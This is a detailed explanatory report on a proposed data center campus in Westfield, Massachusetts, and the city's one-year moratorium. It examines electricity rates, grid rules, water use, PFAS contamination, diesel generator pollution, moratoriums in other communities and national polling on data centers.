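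The region is also changing its capacity auctions, which should make it less likely to repeat PJM's experience. It used to buy capacity three years ahead, but from May 2028 it plans to hold auctions shortly before each season, when it will be much clearer which data centers are about to open. Customers should then pay less for capacity meant for data centers that may never be built.

### When new demand lowers rates

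In much of the country, growing demand has gone along with lower prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center in California, studied average retail prices state by state in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025).

From 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew most and generally rose in states where demand shrank, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of a study. The study also used regression, a statistical method for separating one influence from others, and the link between demand growth and lower prices was among its most stable results.

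As in the transmission example, the likely reason is that much of an electric bill pays for poles, wires and power plants that cost about the same however much electricity people use. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group, found that most of the growth in utilities' costs in recent years came from transmission and distribution, and that extra supply was fairly cheap. The pattern did not seem to differ in states with many data centers.

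This is good evidence against the idea that new demand always raises bills, but weaker evidence about what households pay. Large customers usually pay lower rates, so adding them can reduce a state's average price without saving anyone money. Suppose households buy 100 units at 20 cents each, and a new data center buys 50 units at 8 cents. The average price falls to 16 cents, but the households still pay 20. Cheap power also attracts large users, which could explain part of the link even if the new demand didn't lower prices.

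The study also ends in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. The slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group warn that the past may not be a guide to the future and give PJM as the example. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) also found that growing demand was associated with lower prices nationally, but it urges caution in applying this to sudden, very large data center projects. Wiser's presentation *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (2025) says the effect on prices "could go either way".

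A data center's effect on other people's bills depends mostly on whether the region has power to spare, and New England currently does. Its demand was flat or falling over the past decade, supply has generally been ample, and most of its transmission network is uncongested, according to ISO New England's *Informational Report* (2026). A data center that connected today and paid its full share of network costs might well lower other people's rates slightly.

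But Servistar couldn't get power until about 2031, and by then heat pumps and electric cars will have increased demand. The grid operator also plans to count power plants' contributions more strictly, partly because gas pipelines run short in winter, and it expects this may shrink the surplus. Net imports from New York and Canada were already at a 13-year low in 2025.

### The federal order of June 18

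On the day of Westfield's first vote, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for data centers and other large users or propose new ones. They had 60 days to answer. FERC said it wanted to connect such users faster while protecting other customers.

The order for New England suggests defining a large load as a new customer at a single site with a peak of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69,000 volts. Servistar's campus would qualify because the definition applies to the whole site, not to each building. The 20-megawatt data center that Holyoke blocked would be too small.

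FERC proposed limiting studies for large loads to 60 to 90 days. Flaherty had not yet seen the order when he gave his five-year estimate. He had said earlier that the study would take at least two years. If it accounts for two of the five, a 90-day limit would still leave a wait of a little over three years, because WG&E would have to get the substation built.

FERC also wants a standard agreement that makes customers with large loads pay the costs of serving them, and a searchable public list of the upgrades and their costs. These changes would solve much of the transmission problem, but they would not determine what households pay, because FERC has no power over retail rates. In Westfield, the city-owned utility would still have to write a contract that charged Servistar for all the costs it caused.

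### "Bring your own" generation

In its first reply, on July 20, the grid operator, ISO New England, proposed that new large loads bring their own new generation, much as Governor Healey's framework expects. It also proposed leaving those loads out of the forecast that determines how much capacity the region buys. Unlike in PJM, other customers would then not have to bid against data centers for the same power plants.

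A data center might be ready before its power plant, so the operator wants rules like those of the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States. A large user there can start drawing power early if it accepts that the pool may cut it off when supply is short.

These rules are not in force. FERC gave New England another 90 days in August, and the operator filed its proposed tariff changes on November 13, according to ISO New England's *Large Loads Integration Key Project*. The operator expects to file the detailed rules on generation and capacity in 2027.

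If FERC approves them, they would protect Westfield's residents from higher capacity prices better than Servistar's separate substation does. Residents' bills could still rise in other ways. If Servistar built a gas plant, for example, it would compete with other gas plants for fuel in winter, when pipelines are already full, and could raise energy prices across the region.

The requirement would also be hard for Servistar to meet. The gas generators and batteries in its 2021 plan might not count if they were only for backup. The company might have to build or finance a power plant of several hundred megawatts, and an earlier plan for a gas plant on its site failed.

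### Whether New England power costs too much

Adam Winstanley, the developer who gave up on another Westfield site because of electricity, thinks the question of bills will never come up because data centers do not work anywhere in New England. "It's not a real estate project, it's an energy project," he told The Shoestring. He cited high prices and substations that date from 1975 and run at 90% of capacity. He also said green energy had replaced fossil-fuel plants without adding to total supply, so demand now exceeded supply.

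Part of Winstanley's argument is too strong, because the 24-cent New England average he quoted is a poor guide to what the campus would pay. Most customers' rates include the cost of local wires that the campus would barely use. His view still deserves weight because he has about $1 billion in active projects.

Wholesale energy is much cheaper. ISO New England cited a federal forecast of $64 per megawatt-hour, or 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, for the summer of 2026, and contracts for peak hours in 2030 were trading at just over 6.8 cents. Transmission would add about 1.7 cents for a campus running constantly, at the earlier example's rate of $150,000 per megawatt. The total would be roughly 8 to 8.5 cents before capacity and other charges, in the upper part of the 5-to-10-cent range that Winstanley said operators look for.

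High energy prices alone don't explain why so few data centers have come to New England. The same forecast put PJM's summer price at $69, slightly above New England's, yet PJM has attracted far more data centers. FERC suggested that the lack of a clear process for connecting large users may be another reason. Old substations would matter less to Servistar because it planned to build its own.

Winstanley is more persuasive about how little room the project has for higher electricity costs. Servistar's Erik Bartone said in 2021 that the cost of electricity was "critical" to whether the campus was feasible, according to BusinessWest. At 8 cents or more, a tenant with a choice of regions would have little reason to pick Westfield, and a requirement to finance new generation could easily push the cost above 10 cents.

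## Water, air and health

Kristen Mello argued for the moratorium mostly on health grounds. She cited residents' PFAS exposure and asthma, and said the surrounding bowl of mountains makes air pollution worse. The north side, where Servistar chose its site, lies over the Barnes Aquifer, which feeds some of the city's wells.

Her argument holds even if some of her claims are unproven, because the moratorium lasts only a year and is meant to find out whether a data center could be built safely anywhere in Westfield. The evidence so far is strong on PFAS but weak on asthma and trapped air, and permanent rules will need better evidence.

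### PFAS in residents' blood

By the 1980s, the Barnes Air National Guard Base at the city's airport was training with firefighting foam that contained PFAS. The chemicals seeped into groundwater and reached nearby city wells, according to *PFAS Exposure Assessment*, a study by the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry. The chemicals probably reached private wells too.

In September 2019 the agency tested 459 adults and children from 247 randomly chosen households. They drank city water and had lived north of the Westfield River for at least a year before January 20, 2016, when treatment for PFAS began. Their average blood levels of three PFAS (PFHxS, PFOS and PFOA) were above the national average, and some levels were up to four times higher.

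That is good evidence for Mello's claim of high exposure, although she compared Westfield with the state and the agency compared it with the country. The study covered only the north side, and it measured chemicals in blood, not illness. Mello lives on the north side and was already an activist on PFAS around the airport when the results came out, according to The Westfield News' *WRAFT leader*.

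Most of the exposure is in the past. The city shut down contaminated wells, and every tap sample in 2019 met the federal advisory level at the time, which was 70 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS combined. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency set a limit of 4 parts per trillion for each, so the 2019 results don't show that the water meets today's standard.

A data center could add PFAS if its refrigerants, cooling fluids or fire-suppression chemicals contained them. A proposed amendment to the state Senate's energy bill, *Amendment ID* S3143-35, would make existing data centers that use PFAS-based refrigerants or immersion fluids switch to alternatives by 2031. Digging foundations could also disturb contaminated groundwater, since the site is less than half a mile from the airport. The city could address both risks by requiring groundwater tests and a list of the data center's chemicals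 before construction.

### Asthma and the bowl

Mello told the Planning Board that asthma rates were above the state average, but The Reminder's account of her slides gave no figures. The committee can check this fairly easily, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates adult asthma for each census tract and the state collects figures on schoolchildren. The school figures would be more useful, because the federal estimates come from a statistical model that could miss conditions specific to Westfield.

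Even a high rate wouldn't show that the valley's air is responsible, because smoking, damp housing and traffic also contribute to asthma. The evidence would be stronger if children on the valley floor had more asthma than children in similar housing on higher ground.

Westfield's bowl-shaped terrain could plausibly trap exhaust. On clear, calm nights, cold air sinks into low ground and a layer of warmer air settles above it, which is called a temperature inversion. Exhaust released below the warm layer stays near the ground, where people breathe it. The committee would need to know how often inversions happen in Westfield, and whether exhaust from the north side would drain into the center or pass over it. Particle monitors in both places and temperature readings at several heights could provide much of that information in one winter.

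Inversions would be a serious concern for a power plant that ran every night, but much less of one for a monthly generator test, which an operator could schedule for a windy afternoon.

### How data centers use water

A data center turns its electricity into an equal amount of heat. The University of Southern California (USC, 2026) compares the cooling to a car engine's, where water flows past the hot parts and then has to be cooled.

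Evaporative cooling removes heat by turning water into vapor, usually in a cooling tower. Evaporating one gallon removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so each megawatt of servers needs roughly 400 gallons an hour, or about 3.5 million gallons a year. That fits an Uptime Institute benchmark of millions of gallons per megawatt per year, cited by Oracle (2026).

A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the servers. If fans then cool the liquid in something like a large radiator, almost no water evaporates. But a closed loop can also pass its heat to a cooling tower. The operator Vantage Data Centers says such systems have a similar layout to its own closed loops, except that the towers use large volumes of water around the clock.

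Some designs combine a closed cooling loop with water that evaporates. A developer in Vineland, New Jersey, proposed a closed loop with more than 400 fans and a misting spray for very hot days, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*.

Annual totals can hide a data center's peak water use. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on public water systems, notes that a large data center with evaporative cooling can use over a million gallons on a hot summer day, and that some planned ones may need eight million. A water department has to build its wells, pumps and pipes to meet that peak demand rather than average demand.

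The fans and chillers used in dry cooling need more electricity than evaporative cooling does, especially in hot weather, when the grid is already under strain. A rule that saved water in Westfield could therefore somewhat increase the campus's electricity demand.

### The campus's 400 gallons

In October 2021, Planning Board member Cheryl Crowe asked about Servistar's projection of 400 gallons of water per building. Erik Bartone said this was an average covering both employees and cooling, and that the buildings "aren't going to be big water consumers". The Westfield News didn't give a unit of time, but he presumably meant 400 gallons a day.

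That number is possible only with dry cooling. An average building on the campus would have about 27 megawatts of servers, and evaporating 400 gallons of water would cool them for just over two minutes. If 40 people worked in each building and each used 10 gallons a day, they would use all 400 gallons.

Bartone had described a compatible design at an earlier hearing, saying that data centers in the north and in places where water was expensive were moving to air-cooled systems, The Westfield News reported. Servistar would take its water from the city main and drill no wells. The campus would still use some water from the aquifer, because part of the city's supply comes from wells, but at 4,000 gallons a day the effect would be tiny.

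Water use at other data centers depends heavily on their design. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's consumption, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Thirst for Data* (2026). Two closed-loop projects in Wisconsin are expected to use far less, according to The Daily Reporter (2026). In Batavia, Illinois, a proposed agreement would limit a data center to 1,000 gallons a day and use meters to check compliance, according to Shaw Local (2025).

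| Site | Gallons per day | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google, The Dalles | 1.5 million | Average use in 2025 |
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | 23,000 | Expected average when complete |
| Vantage, Port Washington, Wisconsin | 22,000 | Expected peak |
| Servistar, Westfield | 4,000 | Projection for ten buildings, if daily |
| Batavia, Illinois | 1,000 | Proposed limit |

The sites differ in size, so the table does not rank them by efficiency. Microsoft expects to return about 6 million of its 8.44 million gallons a year to the city system, so it would consume about a third of what it withdraws.

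If Servistar or a later owner switched to full evaporative cooling, the campus could need about 2.6 million gallons of water a day, more than 600 times the projected use. Massachusetts weather doesn't rule out such cooling. The Markley data center in Lowell planned 16 cooling towers as part of an expansion for AI computing, according to *In the Matter of Markley Group, LLC* (2025), a ruling by MassDEP, the state's environmental agency.

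Suzanne Paquette told the council on July 6 that closed-loop systems use much more water than companies disclose. Most of the evidence contradicts her about the loop itself. Microsoft, for example, expects to replace the water in its Mount Pleasant loop only about every six years. But this evidence is mostly companies' own forecasts, and "closed loop" can describe a building that also evaporates water, so Paquette was right to question the term.

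A case in Georgia supports her distrust of disclosure more than her claim about cooling. Fortune (2026) reported that a county there found the developer QTS had used water without paying for it and billed the company $147,474. At the county's stated rate of $6.46 per 1,000 gallons, the bill covered nearly 23 million gallons. The county charged its construction rate, so QTS probably used the water to build the campus, where it promises closed-loop cooling. A utility can avoid such surprises by installing meters and reading them from the first day of construction.

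When Massachusetts drafted rules for its data center sales tax exemption, one critic objected that they did not mention reporting energy or water use, according to GBH (2025). Westfield could require monthly public readings itself.

### The aquifer and Zone II

The Barnes Aquifer is a body of water-bearing sand and gravel that extends north from Westfield into Southampton and beyond. The Shoestring described the campus site as on top of it. State rules give special protection to Zone II, the part of an aquifer that would feed a public well if the well pumped at its approved rate for 180 days with no rain to replenish the groundwater.

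About 35 of the site's 162 acres are in Zone II, and Servistar planned to leave them and the land immediately next to them undisturbed. The Westfield Planning Board counted this in the project's favor. It also noted that three mostly wetland parcels totaling 52 acres had no planned development.

Bartone told the board that Servistar would leave a total of 80 acres unused. Critics had said this was no sacrifice because nobody could build on wetlands. Bartone replied that much of the land was uplands that the company could use. If he was right, the offer was more generous than the critics thought, but a future owner would also have more reason to build there. The city should insist on a permanent conservation restriction instead of relying on a site plan.

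Keeping buildings out of Zone II greatly reduces the risk to city wells, but a spill elsewhere could still do harm. A private well could be closer to the spill, and the Zone II map might change if the city drilled a new well. The foam from the air base shows that pollution can travel through the ground on this side of the city.

Most spilled diesel clings to soil or floats on the water table, where bacteria slowly break it down, while PFAS dissolve and can travel for miles. A diesel leak would probably spread less far than PFAS and give the city more time to clean it up. The committee's aquifer experts could estimate how long a spill at each possible site would take to reach a well.

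### Diesel tanks and the 2021 safeguards

Servistar planned 13 diesel generators for each building, 12 to carry the full load and one spare, for a total of 130 on the finished campus. Each would sit above its own tank of 6,500 to 13,000 gallons, so the campus could store between 845,000 and 1.69 million gallons of diesel. Bartone expected the tanks to be near the smaller size because Eversource's transmission lines had few outages.

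At the October 2021 hearing, Bartone said the tanks would be double-lined and have electronic leak monitors. Richard Salois, the board's alternate member, pointed out that this would not prevent spills during deliveries, because "you have to fill them with a human being and a hose". He also wanted containment around the tanks, and Bartone agreed. Salois was right to focus on deliveries, because even with the smaller tanks, filling all 130 would take more than 90 tanker trucks.

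Bartone also described two fire suppression systems. Offices and loading docks would have a high-pressure system that uses little water, which would limit contaminated runoff. The data halls would have a gas system to remove the oxygen from a fire. He called the gas inert but also mentioned newer, "more biodegradable" chemicals that workers could collect by hand.

Nitrogen and argon are inert gases and contain no PFAS, but some chemical fire suppressants used in data halls are fluorinated and count as PFAS under broad definitions. Because Westfield's PFAS came from firefighting, the Planning Board should have asked for the name of the chemical.

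Another alternate member, Bernard Puza, asked why Servistar didn't use natural gas generators, which would remove most of the spill risk. Bartone said the company had wanted to, but its engineers objected that gas generators take 45 seconds to start. Servistar would install gas pipes from the beginning and could switch to gas when the diesel generators wore out after 12 to 15 years.

Batteries could cover that delay, but a large building would need more storage than Westfield's battery pause allowed. The city's caution about battery fires could therefore have led a developer to choose diesel. The city needs to consider its permanent rules for batteries and data centers together.

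Salois also recommended scrubbers for the exhaust, and Bartone said they were built in. That answer was too vague to enforce, because soot requires a particulate filter, while nitrogen oxides require a catalyst that works poorly until the exhaust is hot. A short monthly test might end before the catalyst gets hot enough to work well.

### How much backup generators pollute

Diesel exhaust contains fine particles, known as PM2.5 because they are less than 2.5 micrometers across. They are small enough to pass deep into the lungs and enter the bloodstream. Diesel exhaust also contains nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and more fine particles downwind.

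Backup generators run during outages and tests. A half-hour test every month would total six hours a year per generator. Federal rules allow up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance and set no limit on emergency use. Operating hours matter more than the number of generators, so Westfield should ask for a limit on hours as well as a generator count.

Many generators together can still produce a lot of pollution. Damian Pitt and two colleagues at Virginia Commonwealth University mapped emissions from 138 data centers in Northern Virginia. Pitt said that, based on total annual pollution, "you'd rather be living next to a natural gas power plant" than a large group of data centers. Westfield's campus would have ten buildings, so it would be a much smaller source than the group they studied.

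Jake Fortes, who lives beside the Markley data center in Lowell, told WBUR that diesel fumes kept him from enjoying his yard (*Opposition to data centers grows in Mass. cities and towns*). He and seven other residents appealed when the state allowed eight more diesel generators, for a total of 27. The president of a nearby office furniture company supported Markley's proposed expansion, saying Markley had improved a run-down site.

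A state hearing officer recommended rejecting the appeal in December 2025, mostly without deciding whether the generators were harmful. Seven residents had not filed sworn statements to show they had a right to appeal. Fortes had filed one, but he had not raised five of the eight objections in writing during the public comment period. Westfield residents who oppose an air permit can avoid the second problem by putting every objection in writing before that period closes.

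### The $99 million estimate from Virginia

The WBUR report also cited *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility* (Cork and Dominici, 2026), which estimated the health damage from one Virginia data center at up to $99 million a year. Michael Cork and Francesca Dominici are at Harvard's public health school, but they did this work through their consulting company for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia nonprofit.

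The researchers began with the maximum pollution the state permit allows in a year from eight gas turbines and 51 diesel generators. One computer model, InMAP, simulated how the pollution would spread and react in the air. About 2.5 million people lived in areas where the pollution would raise the annual average concentration of fine particles by more than 0.01 micrograms per cubic meter.

They then entered the same emissions into COBRA, a federal model that estimates illness and death and assigns them a dollar value. It predicted 3.4 to 6.5 early deaths and 15 new asthma cases a year, with total damages of $53 million to $99 million. Deaths made up nearly all of the damages, at about $14.5 million each.

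InMAP and COBRA broadly agree. Combining the InMAP exposures with the death rate that Cork and Dominici use elsewhere in their report gives five to six deaths a year, which is within COBRA's range, so their arithmetic is probably sound for the emissions they assumed.

The main uncertainty is whether the data center would emit that much. The range of $53 million to $99 million comes from two estimates of how deadly fine particles are and doesn't account for different running hours. Cork and Dominici say the damage would rise or fall with actual emissions. They also left out ammonia from the turbines' pollution controls, which could make the estimate somewhat too low.

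The table compares the Virginia permit with Westfield's diesel generators, assuming that the generators carry the campus's 274 megawatts of computing load and emit as much as the federal standard for large emergency engines allows.

| Source | Nitrogen oxides, tons a year | Fine particles, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Westfield generators, 10 hours | 19 | 0.6 |
| Westfield generators, 100 hours | 193 | 6 |
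| Virginia permit limits | 95 | 56.5 |

In a normal year, the campus would emit about 1% as many fine particles as the Virginia permit allows. In a year with several days of outages, it could emit more nitrogen oxides than Virginia's limit. The Westfield figures include some unburned fuel vapor. Newer engines with full controls would emit far less.

Westfield also has far fewer people nearby. In an interview for Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, Cork said the $99 million estimate was so large partly because the data center was in a populated area. Quoting that figure as a forecast for Westfield would be a serious mistake if its campus ran on grid power.

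The comparison would be much closer if Servistar built its own gas plant, which New England's proposed "bring your own" generation rules might encourage. If such a plant raised fine particle levels across Westfield by 0.137 micrograms per cubic meter, the highest increase in any Virginia community, it would cause about 0.4 early deaths a year among the city's roughly 41,000 residents. At COBRA's values, the cost would be nearly $6 million a year, about two-thirds of the campus's average annual payment under its tax agreement. Harm to people downwind in Holyoke and Springfield would add to the total, and a temperature inversion could increase exposure.

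### Siting rules or a health-based prohibition

Findings that differ by site would help the city write siting rules. If a diesel spill at one industrial lot could reach a city well within months, but a spill at another would take decades, the ordinance could ban fuel tanks on the first lot. If generators were harmful only when many ran at once in still air, the ordinance could require operators to stagger their tests and run them on windy days.

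The city could also set citywide conditions, such as a metered daily limit on water, exhaust filters and a ban on PFAS in cooling and fire systems. Planning Board members have already suggested similar conditions for batteries. In January, one member, Bowen, asked for aquifer limits and a stronger PFAS restriction, according to city minutes.

Independent review would make such rules more effective. *Peer review flags gaps with major Southampton solar project* (Ferland, 2026) reports that reviewers of a solar and battery project above the Barnes Aquifer in Southampton found gaps in its plans for fire response and protecting the water supply. Massachusetts law lets local boards charge applicants for outside experts, so Westfield could get the same scrutiny without paying for it.

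The Board of Health would need stronger evidence to prohibit data centers on health grounds. The committee would have to show that a data center would cause significant harm even on the best site, with dry cooling and the cleanest available generators. High PFAS levels and asthma rates would not be enough, because they are equally good reasons to restrict the diesel trucks that already serve the north side's warehouses.

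On current evidence, it would be hard to justify a citywide ban on data centers that use grid power and run their generators only for tests and outages. The case against a large gas plant in the valley is stronger, but the city could ban on-site power plants without banning data centers.

A board of health could also consider a single project. In November 2026, residents of nearby Hadley urged their board to block a five-megawatt battery system near the town's aquifer (Merzbach, 2026, *Hadley residents urge Board of Health to oppose siting battery storage system*). A decision about one site is easier to support because the board can study the site's equipment, soil and distance to the nearest well.

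## How other communities have acted and what their pauses achieve

Westfield acted early, but several Massachusetts communities acted before it. Shutesbury had its by-law in place by January 2026, and Lowell, a city north of Boston, followed in March. WBUR cited an environmental group, Slingshot, that thought Lowell's moratorium was the first of its kind in the state, though it was probably only the first by a city.

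| Community | Date in 2026 | Form | Length | Trigger, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutesbury | Approved in January | Moratorium and prohibition | Prohibition has no end date | – |
| Lowell | March 10 | Moratorium | 360 days | Expansion of the Markley data center |
| Mansfield | May 5 | Ban above 2 MW | No end date | – |
| Holyoke | June 16 | Ban | No end date | Proposal for a 20 MW data center |
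| Westfield | July 6 | Moratorium | 365 days | Emails from residents |
| Greenfield | September 16 | Moratorium | 365 days, plus up to 180 | – |
| Easthampton | By early November | Moratorium | Temporary | – |
| Northampton | November 5 | Moratorium | One year | Closure of a Coca-Cola plant |
| New Bedford | Still pending on October 27 | Ban | No end date | Planners' need for research time |

In Lowell and Holyoke, residents were reacting to a company's definite plan. The Holyoke proposal, for a site along the Connecticut River, drew weeks of protest before the council voted, as Gelinas (2026) reported in *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers*.

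### Lowell and the Markley data center

The Markley Group, a Boston data and telecommunications company, moved into a former spaghetti factory in Lowell in 2015. Houses stand right beside the site. For years the building attracted curiosity but little controversy, according to GBH (2026). Controversy grew as demand for AI computing rose and Markley expanded. CommonWealth Beacon reported that the company bought more property in the neighborhood and asked the city for permission to store roughly 100,000 more gallons of diesel, but later withdrew the request. The utility National Grid upgraded 199 poles to bring more power to the site.

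In January 2026, Lowell Councilor Kim Scott proposed a pause on new and expanded data centers until the city had updated its zoning. In her motion, which InsideLowell printed, she asked for buffer zones, noise standards, screening, and protection against higher water and electric rates. The council voted unanimously to send it to the city's lawyers. The Planning Board held a hearing on March 2 and recommended the moratorium two days later.

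At the council's March 10 meeting, members of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers wore "Stand with Markley" shirts and testified that the data center had advanced their careers. Neighbors complained about noise, stored diesel and pollution. Just before the vote, a bat flew into the packed chamber and forced a recess, during which councilors and Markley's representatives kept arguing.

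Markley's employees suggested that a moratorium could cost them their jobs. When Councilor Descoteaux asked whether 80 people would really be out of work, a company representative would not say so on the record, according to InsideLowell's *Government Was Happening* (2026). Charlie Desourdy, Markley's chief information officer, said only that hiring might slow. His claim is more believable because the moratorium left the existing data center alone. Much of the electricians' work comes from expansions, so they had more reason to worry than the permanent staff.

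Councilor Rita Mercier voted for the moratorium after saying, "Do I like the neighbors or do I like the union? I'm torn." It passed 10 to 0. Councilor Dan Rourke abstained because he is treasurer of a youth football league that receives money from Markley.

*Lowell Politics* (2026), a local column, gives two reasons for the united vote. The moratorium would end even if the council neglected the issue, and it affected only expansion, so councilors believed current jobs were safe. Similarly, Westfield's councilors could vote for a pause in July without giving up a project they had already approved.

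Markley challenged the moratorium in court. In July it reached an agreement with the city that lets it carry out expansion plans from before March. Devon Cutchins, the company's chief legal officer, told GBH that officials had always made clear that the moratorium did not apply to earlier permits. Sienna Herbert, a resident, called the moratorium "essentially null and void" because it affected future data centers but not Markley's.

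Herbert is right about the plans that worried neighbors most, but the moratorium still covers any expansion Markley thought of later. The company also started a publicity campaign, partly to persuade officials to lift the moratorium, InsideLowell reported. The campaign followed a June 29 public forum on zoning where people shouted speakers down. The campaign may have begun before the agreement, so it is only modest evidence that the moratorium still restricts the company.

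The neighbors got more from their own lawsuit. On July 10 the state's environmental commissioner, Bonnie Heiple, rejected their appeal over Markley's permits for eight more backup generators, according to InsideLowell. A month later, Superior Court Judge C. William Barrett ordered Markley to stop installing four new diesel generators while the residents' case continues, GBH (2026) reported. The residents argue that the state did not adequately consider the pollution in a neighborhood it has designated for extra environmental protection. Jeff Markley, the chief executive, said the judge had seen only a limited set of facts and that the company would win.

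The order is temporary, but it stopped equipment that the moratorium had not stopped. Westfield residents who want to stop a project with valid permits would probably also need to challenge the permits. Lowell's 360-day moratorium ends in early March 2027, about four months before Westfield's, so Westfield may be able to borrow from any rules Lowell writes.

### Northampton, Easthampton, Shutesbury and New Bedford

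Northampton acted without a pending data center proposal. The Coca-Cola plant on Industrial Drive was about to close, and residents worried that an AI data center would replace it (Cammalleri, 2026, *As Coca-Cola plant closes, Northampton weighs rules for AI data centers*). In August, Councilor Laurie Loisel suggested a committee to study whether data centers belonged in the city and under what rules.

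The council voted in October to form the committee, and on November 5 it unanimously adopted a yearlong moratorium. Cammalleri (2026) reported that councilors first debated limits on electricity use and whether to put a Board of Health member on the committee. Westfield should consider including a Board of Health member, because Kristen Mello's inquiry may end up before the board. A member who had followed the inquiry from the beginning could tell the committee early what evidence the board would need.

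Neighboring Easthampton was considering a temporary moratorium in August and had adopted one by the time of Northampton's vote.

Cammalleri counts Shutesbury among the communities that have banned data centers, although its by-law combines a moratorium with a prohibition. New Bedford's proposal also mixes the two. According to *New Bedford advances measure to ban data centers* (Ferguson, 2026), the proposed ban has no end date but is meant to give planners more time to research a way of approving data centers. Having no end date would protect the city if the planners are slow, but it would also leave them without a deadline. A developer could also argue that the ban is really a moratorium and so can't last indefinitely.

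### The national count

GatherGov, a company that follows the meetings of more than 9,000 local governments, counted 632 jurisdictions that had recently paused data centers as of September 10 (Adhikari, 2026, *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*). That is about 7% of the governments it follows. The company's count does not show how many of the pauses are still in force.

Nearly all of these pauses are recent. *Moratorium Nation*, a dataset that begins in 2018, includes almost nothing through 2023 except a handful of pauses on cryptocurrency mining in Washington State. Adoptions rose sharply in 2025 and again in early 2026. Most pauses last 6 to 12 months, so Westfield's one-year pause is at the long end of the normal range.

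By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Georgia alone had almost 40 (Route Fifty, 2026, *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*). Large cities joined in the fall. In October, Milwaukee's council voted unanimously for a pause (Jannene, 2026, *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium*). In November, Salt Lake City adopted a 180-day pause over a proposal on its west side (KSL, *Salt Lake City passes 6-month pause on data centers, seeks future adjustments*).

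### Memphis and Charlotte

On October 20, the Memphis City Council rejected an 18-month moratorium on new data centers on a 6 to 6 tie. It then voted 7 to 5 to halt approvals for 135 days while it reviews its zoning. A meeting on the subject two weeks earlier had led to protests, calls to the police and a fist fight at City Hall, according to Gainor and Reiss (2026), in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*.

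Memphis already has a very large data center, Elon Musk's Colossus, and has agreed to spend a quarter of the facility's tax revenue within five miles of it. That share came to $3.3 million in fiscal year 2026, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*. The city has proposed spending the money on projects such as home repairs and neighborhood cleanup, and the prospect of more revenue probably makes a long pause harder to support. But Councilwoman Rhonda Logan said Musk had been able to build there only because the land was zoned industrial, and that the council controlled only land use. That is a good reason to write rules before a developer buys land.

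Hood County, Texas, is a clearer example of refusal. Its commissioners rejected a pause after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they lacked authority to impose one, according to *From National Conference of State Legislatures* (2026).

On June 8, the city council of Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a 150-day moratorium, due to end on November 5. City staff were to study the effects of data centers and other cities' rules for 75 days, then spend 75 days proposing changes to the city code. The city formed a task force, held six public engagement sessions and worked with the World Resources Institute, a research organization, on a report about the effects. On October 26, the council extended the moratorium to as late as October 18, 2027, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

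The extension allows a pause of up to 497 days, more than three times the original length. During the extra time, the task force will finish its recommendations, and a consultant will help with detailed requirements and policy language. The research institute's report described the effects of data centers but did not recommend specific changes to Charlotte's rules.

### What people tell pollsters

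The University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 1,000 people nationwide whether they supported or opposed building an AI data center in their own community. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction*, published on September 14, 2026, reports that 65% were opposed, 11% were in favor and 24% were neither. Nearly half were strongly opposed. Democrats opposed construction by 76% to 7% and Republicans by 52% to 18%.

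The pollsters also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Environmental damage or the use of natural resources came up in 28% of the answers, land use and local disruption in 15%, distrust of AI and its industry in 13%, and utility bills in 10%. Alexander Theodoridis, a co-director of the poll, concluded that many Americans may not object to data centers in general but do not want one near their homes. At the June hearing, Ray Frappier had suspected the same of residents on Westfield's north side.

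Support for a data center within three miles of people's homes fell from 37% in January to 24% in July, while opposition rose from 28% to 41%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported 50% opposition in October.

Poll results differ partly because of question wording, though mentioning AI seems to matter little. In an April test by Change Research (2026), support for building data centers nationally was 35% when the question mentioned AI and 37% when it did not.

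Unlike the other surveys, Climate Power's *POLLING MEMO* reported clear support, with voters favoring data centers powered by clean energy by 25 percentage points. Pollsters interviewed 5,428 people in late January and early February, before much of the recent shift in opinion. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and its question offered people a benefit that the other surveys' questions did not. Still, the result suggests that some opposition depends on how a data center operates, which a city can partly control through zoning.

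None of these polls measured opinion in Westfield. They make it less likely that a few organizers alone filled the council chamber in June, but they can't show what residents would think of a particular project with a particular tax payment.

### Time to write rules

The main argument for a moratorium is that it gives a city time. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) adds that officials must use that time to gather data, be more open with the public, and work with both residents and the industry.

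Very few pauses are old enough to show whether cities do this. St. Charles, Missouri, paused data centers for a year in August 2025 and had a permanent ban by the following August. Groton, Connecticut, also went from a one-year pause to a ban, but only on larger data centers. Charlotte extended its pause, as did Marietta, Georgia, whose pause now runs until the end of 2027, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Marietta City Council Extends Data Center Moratorium Through 2027* (2026).

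Marshalltown, Iowa, is close to finishing its data center zoning ordinance. At a November meeting, its council passed the ordinance's second reading and extended the city's moratorium by 60 days, to January 22, 2027, according to Times Republican's *Council passes second reading of data center zoning ordinance* (2026). A short extension with a draft already before the council is much easier to defend than one that restarts the research.

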